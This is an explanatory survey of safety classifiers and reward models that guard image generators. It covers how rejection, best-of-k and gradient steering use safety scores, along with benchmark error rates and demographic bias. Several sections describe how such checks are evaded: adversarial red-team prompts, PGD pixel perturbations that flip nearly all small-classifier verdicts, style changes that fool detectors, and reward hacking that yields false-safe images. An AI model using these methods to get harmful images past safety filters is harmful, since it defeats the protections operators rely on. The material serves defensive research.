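# Safety Reward Models in Image Generation: Their Use Against Malicious Prompts, and Whether Optimized Inputs Can Evade Them

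## How image generators work and where a safety score enters

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Many of the best-known generators, including the openly available Stable Diffusion family, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on more than two billion captioned images from the web. Those images include violence and pornography, so the generator can produce such material too, and some users want it to. A *malicious prompt* is one meant to obtain harmful images, whether its wording is open or disguised.

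One defence is a *safety scorer*, a second model that takes an image and returns a number estimating how safe it is. A reward model is a model whose output an optimizer maximizes in place of a goal that nobody can compute directly. A safety scorer becomes a *safety reward model* when somebody adjusts images, or the generator itself, to raise its score. Because the score is only an estimate, some unsafe images score as safe, and optimization may produce these *false-safe images* instead of safe ones. How likely that is depends on what the optimizer can change, which depends on how the generator works.

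### From noise and a prompt to a picture

The prompt first goes through a text encoder, often CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers called the *prompt embedding*, which is the only form of the prompt that the rest of the generator uses. These numbers can change by tiny amounts, whereas a word can only be swapped for another word. An embedding can also take values that no wording would produce.

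Image generators usually denoise a compressed version of the image, called the latent, instead of its pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this design. An autoencoder compresses each image into a much smaller latent array, and after diffusion a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The text enters through cross-attention layers, which let each part of the latent draw on the relevant parts of the text embedding. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the latent has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers.

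In training, the developers take the latent $x_0$ of a real image and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The schedule $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost all image) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as the step number $t$ rises. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture and must predict the noise in it. Generation runs the other way, from pure noise $x_T$ down to a finished $x_0$. A standard rule for each step is the DDIM update, from Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*:

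$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z_t, \qquad \hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_0$ is the network's current estimate of the finished image, found by subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling. The middle term adds most of the predicted noise back, because a single estimate from a very noisy image is poor and the sampler should move only a little way towards it. The last term adds fresh random noise $z_t$, scaled by $\sigma_t$. If $\sigma_t = 0$ at every step, the sampler adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise and the prompt completely determine the image.

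The *noise trajectory* is all the random numbers used to generate one image: the starting noise $x_T$ and every later $z_t$. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps, Peng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization*, count 50 × 16,384 of them, or about 819,000. A random number generator usually supplies these numbers, but they are inputs, so an optimizer can choose them instead.

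So far the prompt has only a weak hold on the result. Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed, strengthens it. At each step the network makes one noise prediction with the embedding $c$ and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

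Suppose that for one number in the latent the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At $w = 10$, a common setting, the sampler uses 11 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.2 = 1.3, so the prompt's contribution grows from 0.1 to 1.1. Some papers write the same rule with a scale $s = 1 + w$, so their "guidance scale" is one higher. Guidance is a large part of why generators follow prompts closely, including malicious ones.

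Newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction and speed of travel from noise towards an image) and the sampler takes small steps along it. These systems still use the loop, the embedding and the starting noise. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) apply the same safety intervention to diffusion and flow-matching models, changing the predicted noise in diffusion models and the predicted velocity in flow-matching models.

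### Why a score can reach back to the inputs

Every operation in the loop is an addition, a multiplication or a pass through a neural network, and all of these have derivatives. The finished image is therefore a differentiable function of the embedding $c$ and the noise trajectory $\tau$. If a differentiable safety scorer then rates the image, the chain rule can be applied backwards through the scorer, the decoder and all the denoising steps to compute the gradient of the score. This gradient gives how much the score would change if each number in $c$ or $\tau$ increased slightly. Prompt-Noise Optimization, the defence that Peng and colleagues propose, follows this gradient to adjust $c$ and $\tau$ together.

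This approach takes a lot of memory, because the computation has to go back through the whole loop. It also requires access to the internals of the generator and the scorer, which a user of a commercial service does not have. Finally, the gradient stops at the embedding. Wording changes in discrete steps, so optimizing the text itself requires some kind of discrete search.

### Score, verdict and the four uses

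A safety score is a graded number, and comparing it with a threshold gives a verdict of safe or unsafe. Han and Lee use a score that rises with danger and count an image as unsafe when its score exceeds 0.5. Images scoring 0.51 and 0.99 therefore get the same verdict, although the first is barely over the threshold. Gradient methods cannot use the verdict, because a small change in the image nearly always leaves it unchanged. They can use the score, because its gradient indicates how to change the image to raise or lower it. This makes the score more useful to a defender than the verdict, but also easier to exploit.

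Image generators can use a safety score in four ways. The simplest is to reject finished images that score badly, as the checker that comes with Stable Diffusion does. A system can also select, by generating $k$ images independently and keeping the one with the best score (*best-of-k*). It can steer toward a better score by changing an image's course during generation, or by generating again from altered noise or an altered embedding. Finally, developers can train the generator on the score, changing its weights so that all later images tend to score better. Han and Lee describe two established ways to train generators on any reward. Reinforcement learning treats the final image's score as a reward for the denoising steps that led to it, while direct backpropagation propagates the reward back through those steps.

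These methods overlap. If a user keeps generating images until one passes the checker, rejection becomes a kind of selection. Han and Lee train a small controller that steers the generator without changing its weights. Some steering needs no scorer. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) feeds the generator a list of unsafe concepts as text and guides each step away from the resulting prediction, relying on what the generator already learned about those concepts.

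Researchers mostly compare such defences by reporting an *inappropriate percentage*, the share of generated images that a specified judge rates unsafe. The percentage can differ between judges, even for the same images.

### The prompts

An openly malicious prompt names the harmful content it asks for, so a text filter has a fair chance of catching it. An indirect prompt leads to a harmful image without using any objectionable wording. An *adversarial prompt* is found by a program that searches for text on which the safeguards fail, and it may not resemble anything a person would write.

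Most of the evidence on ordinary wording comes from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of prompts that Schramowski and colleagues published. They chose 26 keywords and phrases covering seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each one, they searched Lexica, a site that stores images with the prompts behind them, and collected the prompts of the top 250 images. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts, with an average length of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Because the search matched keywords to images rather than to prompt text, a mildly worded prompt could enter the set if its image matched a keyword.

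The best reason to score the image is that mildly worded prompts can still produce harmful images. A standard toxicity scorer for text marked only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter that relied on it would have let more than 98% through. When Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, their two image classifiers together flagged 39% of the results. The rate ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

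I2P has a weakness as a test of defences against malice, though. Real users wrote the prompts, but their intentions are unknown, and some may have got gruesome pictures they did not want. Nothing in the collection method suggests that any of them was trying to get past a particular defence. Researchers also often use only part of the set. Peng and colleagues keep the 331 prompts whose labels give a predicted rate of inappropriate images above 90%. This subset is a much harder test than the full set, so percentages from the two are not comparable.

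Researchers often take adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a red-teaming tool by Yu-Lin Tsai and colleagues (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The tool combines a harmless starting text with a text encoder's representation of a harmful concept, such as violence or nudity. Peng and colleagues test on 50 prompts from the violence subset and describe the tool's prompts as unreadable. *VideoEraser* (2025) reports that the nudity subset comes in three versions of 95 prompts each. The tool works offline from the text encoder and needs no access to the image generator, so a fixed list of its prompts is not tuned to the defence under test. A good result on such a list shows resistance to old attacks, but an attacker who studies the new defence may do better.

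The usual measure here is the *attack success rate*, the share of adversarial prompts that yield an unsafe image from the defended system. Some definitions are stricter than others. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) counts a success only if a text filter classifies the prompt as harmless and an image judge flags at least one of the images. Newer generators are still vulnerable. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) adapted Ring-A-Bell to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and reports a success rate of 58.08% without a defence and 25.21% with its proposed defence.

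### Fooling the score by accident and on purpose

A defender who selects, steers or trains optimizes towards the safety score because it is a computable stand-in for what they want, which is safe images. If the search produces a false-safe image, that is an accident the defender would want to know about. An attacker optimizes the prompt to get a harmful image past the safeguards, so if the output is checked with a safety score, a false-safe image is the attacker's goal.

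Researchers noticed early, in a related problem, that an image generator might fool a classifier by accident. Before classifier-free guidance, a common way to improve samples was to follow the gradient of a separate image classifier during generation. Ho and Salimans pointed out that this can be read as an adversarial attack on the classifier, and asked whether the method did well on classifier-based quality measures only for that reason. Steering by the gradient of a safety score has the same form, so it may fool the safety classifier even when nobody intends harm.

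The two cases call for different evidence. A defender can check for accidents with an *independent judge*, a second safety evaluator that was not used in the optimization. If the judge also rates the images safe, the optimizer has probably not just exploited the first scorer's quirks. That result provides little evidence about an attacker, who can search for prompts that defeat the scorer alone or both evaluators. Conversely, a scorer that withstands every known adversarial prompt may still fail when the defender optimizes against it, because the defender's gradient changes hundreds of thousands of noise values that an attacker limited to typing prompts does not control.

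*Over-optimization*, or reward hacking, is raising a score by exploiting its errors instead of achieving what it is meant to measure. It can happen even with an accurate scorer. Suppose a malicious prompt yields 100 images, of which 94 are unsafe and score low, four are safe and score 0.90, and two are unsafe but score 0.95 by mistake. The scorer is right about 98 of them. If the system rejects everything below 0.5, six images remain, and two of those are unsafe. If it keeps only the highest-scoring image, the user always gets an unsafe one. Stronger optimization makes the result worse in this example because the highest scores happen to be errors. Whether that is true of a real system has to be tested. The question matters more with gradient methods, because they can reach images that random sampling would practically never produce.

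One natural precaution is to limit how far the optimizer may go. That needs a measure of distance from the *reference distribution*, the images the unmodified generator would produce for a given prompt, with their probabilities. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*. For an optimized distribution $p$ and a reference distribution $q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

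in units called nats. Take two outcomes only, and let the unmodified generator give an unsafe image with probability 0.9 and a safe one with probability 0.1. An optimizer that brings this to 0.5 and 0.5 has moved the distribution by 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats. (The order matters: with $p$ and $q$ exchanged the answer is 0.37.) An optimizer that makes every image safe has moved it by ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats. If only one image in a thousand was safe to begin with, the figure is 6.91.

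Producing only safe images from a malicious prompt therefore always requires some divergence from the reference distribution, and it requires more when the prompt produces harm more reliably. If a defender allows no divergence, safety cannot improve. KL divergence also does not show whether the change made the images safer. If safe and false-safe images each make up one in ten images in the reference distribution, an optimizer that produces only false-safe images diverges by the same 2.30 nats as one that produces only safe images.

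## Models that score image safety and how often they err

Most safety scorers combine a large general-purpose network with a small classifier that judges safety. The large network is usually CLIP, whose text encoder many generators use to turn prompts into embeddings. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called its *features*, and pictures with similar content get similar lists. A developer can train the classifier on these features with a few thousand labelled images, far fewer than a large network would need to learn from raw pixels.

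### Q16 and other small classifiers

Q16 appears in many studies of safe image generation, but Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, originally built it to help people document large image collections. The name refers to a questionnaire item that asks dataset creators whether any of their data might offend, threaten or cause anxiety.

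They began with two short sentences, one describing an image of something positive and one describing an image of something negative, and passed both through CLIP's text encoder. Then they adjusted the two resulting embeddings, $z_+$ and $z_-$, by gradient descent until labelled images lay closer to the correct one. CLIP itself stayed unchanged. For an image with features $e$, Q16 computes the cosine similarity to each embedding and converts the pair into a probability:

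$$s_\pm = \frac{e\cdot z_\pm}{\|e\|\,\|z_\pm\|}, \qquad p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+}+e^{s_-}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_+-s_-)}}$$

Q16 ranks images only by the difference $s_+ - s_-$. When all the vectors have length one, this difference measures how far an image's features point in a single fixed direction. The difference can change for reasons that have little to do with harm.

The labels came from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), 2,941 images that 2,716 people rated from morally bad to morally good. Schramowski and his co-authors treated the 962 images with a mean rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and the 712 above 3.5 as counterexamples. Q16 correctly classified 96.3% of held-out images from these two groups. This test was easier than real use because it excluded images with middling ratings, on which people are least sure.

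Schramowski and colleagues ran Q16 on about 1.33 million images from ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, and it flagged 40,501. The most common were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, but it also flagged 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders. The team expected people to review these results, and advised against removing images just because Q16 had flagged them. Researchers in image generation often use Q16's output without such a review.

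Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, describe Q16 and four other scorers that were in common use at the time:

| Scorer | Base network | Training images | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | CLIP | SMID images with moral ratings | Morally positive or negative |
| MHSC (multi-headed safety classifier) | CLIP with five small classifiers | 800 AI-generated images | Separate verdicts for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political content |
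| NSFW Detector | CLIP with a small neural network | Part of LAION-400M, a web collection | Sexual content or nudity |
| Stable Diffusion's original safety checker | CLIP | None listed | Whether the image is too close to any of 20 sensitive concepts |
| NudeNet | Xception, an older image network | About 160,000 automatically labelled real images | Explicit or not (a companion detector locates explicit areas) |

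Stable Diffusion's checker compares the image's features with the text embeddings of 20 concepts, such as "nude", and blocks the image if any similarity passes a preset threshold. Judging by the examples that Qu and colleagues give, all 20 concern sex or nudity, so the checker does little against other harms. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a project that collected harmful images from volunteers' prompts, reports that the checker flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked unsafe. Other image classifiers in the same project caught 99.5% of the unsafe images in the sexual category, 58.8% in the violent category and 30% in the hate category, though the hate category had only 12 images.

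### How training images create blind spots

Q16 has the opposite weakness because its training data, SMID, lacks examples of explicit nudity, so its two learned embeddings were not trained to separate explicit images from harmless ones. Peng and colleagues, who use Q16 as the score in their Prompt-Noise Optimization, tested Q16 on SMID and on a public collection of explicit and harmless images. They also used images from both collections to train a replacement, a three-layer network that takes unchanged CLIP features as input.

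| Scorer and test set | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 on SMID | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Q16 on explicit-image set | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Replacement on SMID | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Replacement on explicit-image set | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Precision is the share of flagged images that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe images that the scorer flags. On the explicit-image set, Q16 missed about three in four unsafe images and did worse overall than random guessing. The replacement also works from CLIP features, so those features must contain the information needed to recognize nudity, but Q16's two embeddings use it poorly. Q16 did flag some nude pictures in ImageNet, but it is too unreliable to use to detect nudity.

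Q16's accuracy on SMID is also lower here than the 96.3% its developers reported. They used several versions of CLIP and more than one rating cut-off, so the two figures may come from different variants of Q16 or different selections of test images. A paper that says only that it used Q16 as its judge therefore doesn't fully specify which version it used.

The replacement's results need some caution too, because its training and test images came from the same two collections. Qu and colleagues trained similar small networks on CLIP features with their own images. These networks reached an F1 score of 0.859 on held-out images from the same collection, but 0.365 on SMID. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, and is high only when both are high. Training on the missing images can fix a known weakness, but the new scorer may have others that a test on its own collection cannot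 reveal.

### Real photographs and generated images

Generated images differ from photographs in style, layout and noise, so a scorer trained on photographs may handle them badly. Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench to test this. They derived 158 search phrases from eleven categories of harm in the content policy of DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. They used these phrases to search LAION-5B, a collection of web images, for real images and Lexica for generated ones. Three authors labelled 12,932 images and set aside 2,786 as unusable, which left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe.

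Sexual content is the category that the most scorers cover. The F1 scores there were:

| Scorer | Real images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MHSC | 0.692 | 0.815 |

NSFW Detector and NudeNet, both trained on real images, did worse on generated ones, while MHSC, trained on generated images, did better on them. The training images may explain this, but the real and generated sets also differed in content, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. For example, Q16's F1 for hate fell from 0.641 on real images to 0.336 on generated ones, while its F1 for shocking images rose from 0.630 to 0.836.

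Qu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that controlled for content, after noticing that many of the misclassified generated images were paintings or grids of small pictures. They took unsafe photographs that NudeNet, NSFW Detector or Q16 had classified correctly, and made versions in the style of an oil painting, at six strengths, and versions arranged in grids. They discarded originals whose content had changed in the process, which left 17 photographs and 153 variations. Accuracy generally fell as the painting style became stronger and as the grids got larger. The sample is small, and people may disagree about whether a painted nude is as unsafe as a photographed one. Still, style alone changed the classifiers' output, and a user can ask a generator for a style in plain words.

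UnsafeBench is now an old test, and most of its generated images came from early versions of Stable Diffusion. Newer systems produce far more realistic pictures, which might be closer to the photographs in older training sets, but the benchmark cannot be used to test this.

### Vision-language judges

A vision-language model takes an image and a text instruction and replies in text. A developer can use one as a safety scorer by giving it an image and asking, for example, whether the image is safe, often with a written policy. The model replies with a verdict, but it also computes a probability for each possible next word, so the probability of "unsafe" or "yes" can serve as a graded score. Such a model can cover more types of harm than a small classifier, and its operator can change the instructions without retraining it.

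UnsafeBench tested three general-purpose models in this role. The best was GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, with an overall F1 of 0.709. No smaller classifier covered all eleven categories. Q16 and NudeNet together, with an image counted as unsafe if either flagged it, reached 0.665 on the categories the pair covers. GPT-4V's F1 also varied with the wording of the instruction. It was 0.61 when the model was only asked for a classification, 0.68 when it was also given the definitions of harm, and 0.71 when it was also told to ignore its own definitions. Judging 1,000 images cost about $20 and took 50 minutes.

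Small classifiers are still used partly because they take little compute to run. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) labels its generated training images with Q16 and NudeNet, and counts an image as safe only if both classify it as safe. Low compute matters even more to a defender who generates and scores many images for every prompt.

Developers later trained vision-language models specifically for moderation. LlavaGuard judges images against nine categories. Operators can exempt a category or adjust its rules but cannot add one. Google built ShieldGemma 2 for the same purpose. Meta's Llama Guard 4 accepts text and images together, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes it as a 12-billion-parameter model cut down from Llama 4 Scout. GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

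Specialized training has not always helped. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these models on nine UnsafeBench categories. ShieldGemma 2 has an overall F1 of 47.3 out of 100, and QwenGuard-7B, another safety-trained model, has 43.6. GLM-4V-9B, a general-purpose model without safety training, has 56.5. Piao and colleagues' own model, SafeGuard-VL, reaches 72.2. They attribute the gap to overfitting, since developers usually train a moderation model on a single policy and it then does badly under another. A model may therefore score low on UnsafeBench partly because it correctly follows its own policy. ShieldGemma 2 scores 72.9 on sexual content but only 15 on self-harm, so its overall score is a poor guide to what it would miss.

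SafeGuard-VL was trained in two stages to try to avoid this problem. In the first, the model learned only to describe about 100,000 harmful images accurately, because the original model's descriptions of them tended to be vague or softened. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for giving the correct verdict under whichever policy accompanied the image. The first stage alone brought the F1 to 67, so much of the improvement seems to have come from recognizing harm.

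*SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, also takes the policy as an input and checks an image against it rule by rule. It can give a quick verdict or reason at length first. On a benchmark that its developers designed, where the rules changed from case to case, it was right 74.15% of the time when it reasoned first, compared with 64.65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

Longer reasoning may not be the improvement these judges need most. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents ResponseGuard, which reads a verdict from the model's internal representation in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. Its 2-billion-parameter version outperformed a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model at judging whether an assistant's replies were harmful, and took about 1/150 of the time. It fell behind on image-only cases, which are what a safety scorer for an image generator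 normally receives. The paper suggests that the image encoders, which both designs leave unchanged in training, may be the cause. It also found that the reasoning model directed almost no attention to the image when it produced its verdict. If the weakness is in the image encoder, longer reasoning will not fix it.

### Small changes to the pixels

A scorer that is accurate on ordinary images can still misclassify an image after a change that no viewer would notice. Qu and colleagues tested this on images that each scorer had classified correctly. They changed each pixel value by at most 0.01 and compared random noise with three kinds of adversarial noise, which uses the scorer's gradient to cause a misclassification. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps within the limit, was the strongest of the three against most scorers. The table gives the share of these AI-generated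 images that each scorer still classified correctly after the noise was added.

| Scorer | Random noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| MHSC | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| NudeNet | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| LLaVA (vision-language model) | 0.959 | 0.587 |
| InstructBLIP (vision-language model) | 0.999 | 0.565 |

Random noise had almost no effect on the small classifiers, but projected gradient descent (PGD) reversed nearly all of their correct classifications. Almost every image they classify correctly therefore has a close variant that looks the same but that they misclassify, and a search along the gradient finds it quickly. This matters when somebody optimizes against the safety score. However, the test did not include an image generator, which would restrict the possible pixel changes.

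The vision-language models were more robust. Qu and colleagues attribute this to their large pre-trained components, and note that NudeNet, the only scorer trained from scratch, had the worst average. However, attacking a vision-language model meant steering its text reply towards one particular answer, which may be harder to do in the same number of steps. Fine-tuning also helped a great deal. PerspectiveVision, a version of LLaVA fine-tuned on UnsafeBench images, kept 92.6% of its correct verdicts under PGD on held-out UnsafeBench images and 88.6% on images from MHSC's collection, although it had not been trained on adversarial images. The test excluded GPT-4V because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to its gradients.

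Most scorers were also less robust on generated images than on real ones. They tended to give generated images less confident scores, closer to the threshold, so a smaller change to the image can move its score across it.

### Why scorers disagree and what a threshold trades

Two scorers can give the same image different verdicts without either malfunctioning, for example because they cover different categories. NudeNet cannot flag a bloody scene without nudity, and its "safe" verdict means only that it found no explicit content. Commercial services also differ in what they cover. When Qu and colleagues wrote, Google's image moderation service had categories for adult, spoof, medical, violent and racy content, while Microsoft's covered only adult and racy images.

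Even within a category, policies may set different limits. Piao and colleagues built a test called SafeEditBench, in which an image editor turned each unsafe picture into a nearly identical safe one, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. Human annotators then labelled the same 62 pairs under five policies. The share of images labelled unsafe ranged from zero under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which banned even a kiss, so a model that gives each image one fixed score cannot be right under all five.

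People disagree about whether an image is safe even when they apply the same policy. The UnsafeBench annotators read the same definitions, but their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.47, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of a scorer's apparent errors are therefore images that a second person would have labeled the same way the scorer did.

These differences can change how good a defence looks. Peng and colleagues compared Q16 with a panel of four vision-language models, which counted an image as inappropriate if at least two members flagged it. For one defence, which edits the generator's weights to remove unwanted concepts, Q16 rated 80% of images inappropriate and the panel rated 25% inappropriate. For Safe Latent Diffusion, tested on Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts, the figures were 12% from Q16 and 32% from the panel. Because Q16's figure was higher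 in one case and lower in the other, no constant correction can convert its percentages into the panel's.

Scorers also differ in where they set the threshold. If a high score means safe, raising the threshold blocks more unsafe images but also more harmless ones. For hateful images, UnsafeBench reports that Q16 missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe images, while GPT-4V missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%. Q16 had the higher F1 score (0.533 against 0.423), but an operator whose priority is keeping hate symbols out might still prefer GPT-4V.

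The balance also depends on how common harmful images are. Suppose a service produces 10,000 images, of which 100 are hateful, and these error rates apply. Q16 would let about 31 hateful images through and block about 1,640 harmless ones. GPT-4V would let about 14 through and block about 4,210. False alarms would probably be rarer in practice, because UnsafeBench collected its safe images by searching for harmful phrases, so many look suspicious. But even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most blocked images are harmless when harmful requests are rare. Missed harmful images become the larger problem when most prompts are malicious.

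A threshold also cannot block an unsafe image that the scorer confidently rates as safe, such as one with a symbol it does not recognize, without blocking a large share of harmless images too. In UnsafeBench, 58 hateful images passed both Q16 and GPT-4V, including some that showed neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols.

### Demographic bias in reward models

Average error rates can hide differences between groups of people. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues at Princeton and Harvard audited six models that developers use to score and improve generated images. Three of them, PickScore, ImageReward and HPS, predict human preferences. The others were VQAScore, CLIP and an aesthetic predictor. None of the six is a safety scorer, though the people whose ratings trained ImageReward rated harmlessness among other qualities.

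One part of the audit compared scores for matched pictures of people that differed mainly in apparent race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest". For prompts about occupations, the models tended to give higher scores to pictures of the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States. Some pictures within a set also differed in details such as earrings or background, but the pattern appeared across several collections.

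In the other part, the researchers adjusted a generator's starting noise to raise each score. The prompts described ordinary scenes, such as a person holding a phone. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of images that an NSFW classifier flagged by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. Optimizing for human preference can therefore add sexual content that nobody requested, which a safety score would then have to counteract.

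Optimization also changed the apparent race of people in the images. The researchers started from pictures of people whom a classifier labelled Asian, Black or Latino, and used prompts that did not mention race. After optimization, the classifier labelled 89.2% of them White with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. When the researchers instead optimized a simple measure of fine detail that was not learned from data, the average across the same three groups was about 20%. So some of the change comes from optimization itself, but HPS and ImageReward add much more. The classifier assigned race by comparing CLIP features with those of reference portraits, so its errors may affect the exact percentages.

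These findings are a reason to check whether image safety scorers treat groups unequally, particularly scorers built on CLIP, because the audit found that CLIP's own scores differed by race. They do not establish that Q16 or LlavaGuard does so. The overall percentage of images scored as inappropriate would not reveal whether a scorer passes sexualized pictures of one group more readily than those of another. The audit's method would apply directly to these scorers. Researchers could score matched images that differ only in the person shown, then compare the rates of missed harm and false alarms for each group.

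## Rejecting, selecting and steering images as they are generated

### Rejection and its ceiling

The simplest way to use a safety score is to reject images that score as unsafe. This works with any generator, including one whose internals the operator cannot access. The system can then refuse the request or try again with fresh noise until an image passes.

Suppose a malicious prompt produces a safe image 25% of the time and a false-safe image (an unsafe one that the scorer accepts) another 2% of the time. If the scorer accepts every safe image, it accepts 27 images in every 100, and two of those 27, or 7.4%, are unsafe. Drawing more images doesn't change this rate, because each new image has the same chances as the last.

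Retrying does change how often the user gets an image at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the relevant formula for language models that make several attempts at a problem, and it holds for any generator whose attempts are independent. Let $a$ be the probability that an image is both safe and accepted, and $s$ the probability that it is accepted. With up to $N$ attempts, the user receives a safe image with probability

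$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

In the example, $a = 0.25$ and $s = 0.27$. A single attempt gives the user a safe image 25% of the time, an unsafe one 2% of the time and nothing 73% of the time. With ten attempts, the user gets a safe image 88.6% of the time, an unsafe one 7.1% of the time and nothing 4.3% of the time. Retrying makes the service more useful, but it also more than triples the chance that a malicious user gets what they asked for.

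A scorer that rejects some safe images but never accepts an unsafe one has no such ceiling. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), which concerns scorers of step-by-step reasoning, points out that enough extra attempts fully make up for wrongly rejected answers, but wrongly accepted answers limit accuracy no matter how many attempts are made. Real safety scorers make both mistakes, and rejecting safe images raises the share of accepted images that are unsafe. If the scorer in the example rejected half of the safe images, it would accept 12.5 safe images and two unsafe ones per hundred, so 13.8% of accepted images would be unsafe.

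The ceiling is also worse for more harmful prompts. The scorer in the example wrongly accepts 2 of every 75 unsafe images. At the same error rate, on a prompt that gives only one safe image in a hundred tries, it will accept that image and about 2.6 unsafe ones, so about 73% of the images it accepts will be unsafe. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relation for mathematical problems and checks it by having human experts re-mark answers that an automatic verifier had passed. The more attempts a problem had needed, the larger the share of wrong answers among those that passed. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) proves a related result, that on hard prompts the probability of a false acceptance rises with the number of samples. An image that passes after thirty rejections should therefore be trusted less than one that passes at once, even if both have the same score, and limiting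 the number of attempts is a simple precaution.

### Choosing the best of several images

Best-of-k always returns an image, the one with the highest score. Iyengar shows that as $k$ grows, the quality of that image depends only on how reliable the scorer is at the very top of its range, not on its average reliability above a threshold. Best-of-k can therefore be better or worse than rejecting images below a threshold, depending on whether the scorer's mistakes cluster near the threshold or at the top.

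Peng and colleagues measured best-of-k on their 331 hard I2P prompts, using Q16 both to select the image and to evaluate the result. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone and with Safe Latent Diffusion guidance.

| $k$ | Stable Diffusion 1.5, rated unsafe | Expected if every prompt had a 73% rate | With Safe Latent Diffusion, rated unsafe | Seconds per prompt (Stable Diffusion 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
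| 1 | 73% | 73% | 42% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 43% | 4.3% | 9% | 24.5 |
| 20 | 35% | 0.18% | 5% | 50.0 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.008% | 3% | 75.0 |
| 40 | 23% | 0.0003% | 3% | 105.5 |

If each image had a 73% chance of being unsafe whatever the prompt, all ten would be unsafe with probability $0.73^{10}$, or about 4%. The measured figure is ten times that. Images drawn from the same prompt are independent, but some prompts yield unsafe images more often than others, and some almost always do. Generating ten or even forty images helps little with those prompts.

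Suppose, for illustration, that 18% of the prompts always give an unsafe image, 40% give one 95% of the time, and the remaining 42% give one 40% of the time. The average at $k=1$ is then 73%, and the expected figures for the other rows are 42%, 32%, 27% and 23%, close to what Peng and colleagues measured. Other mixtures would also fit, but any that does must include many prompts that rarely give a safe image.

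Language models show the same pattern. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) already divided tasks into easy and hard ones in its model of repeated sampling. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would have had a 96% chance of solving any given one at least once in ten tries. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

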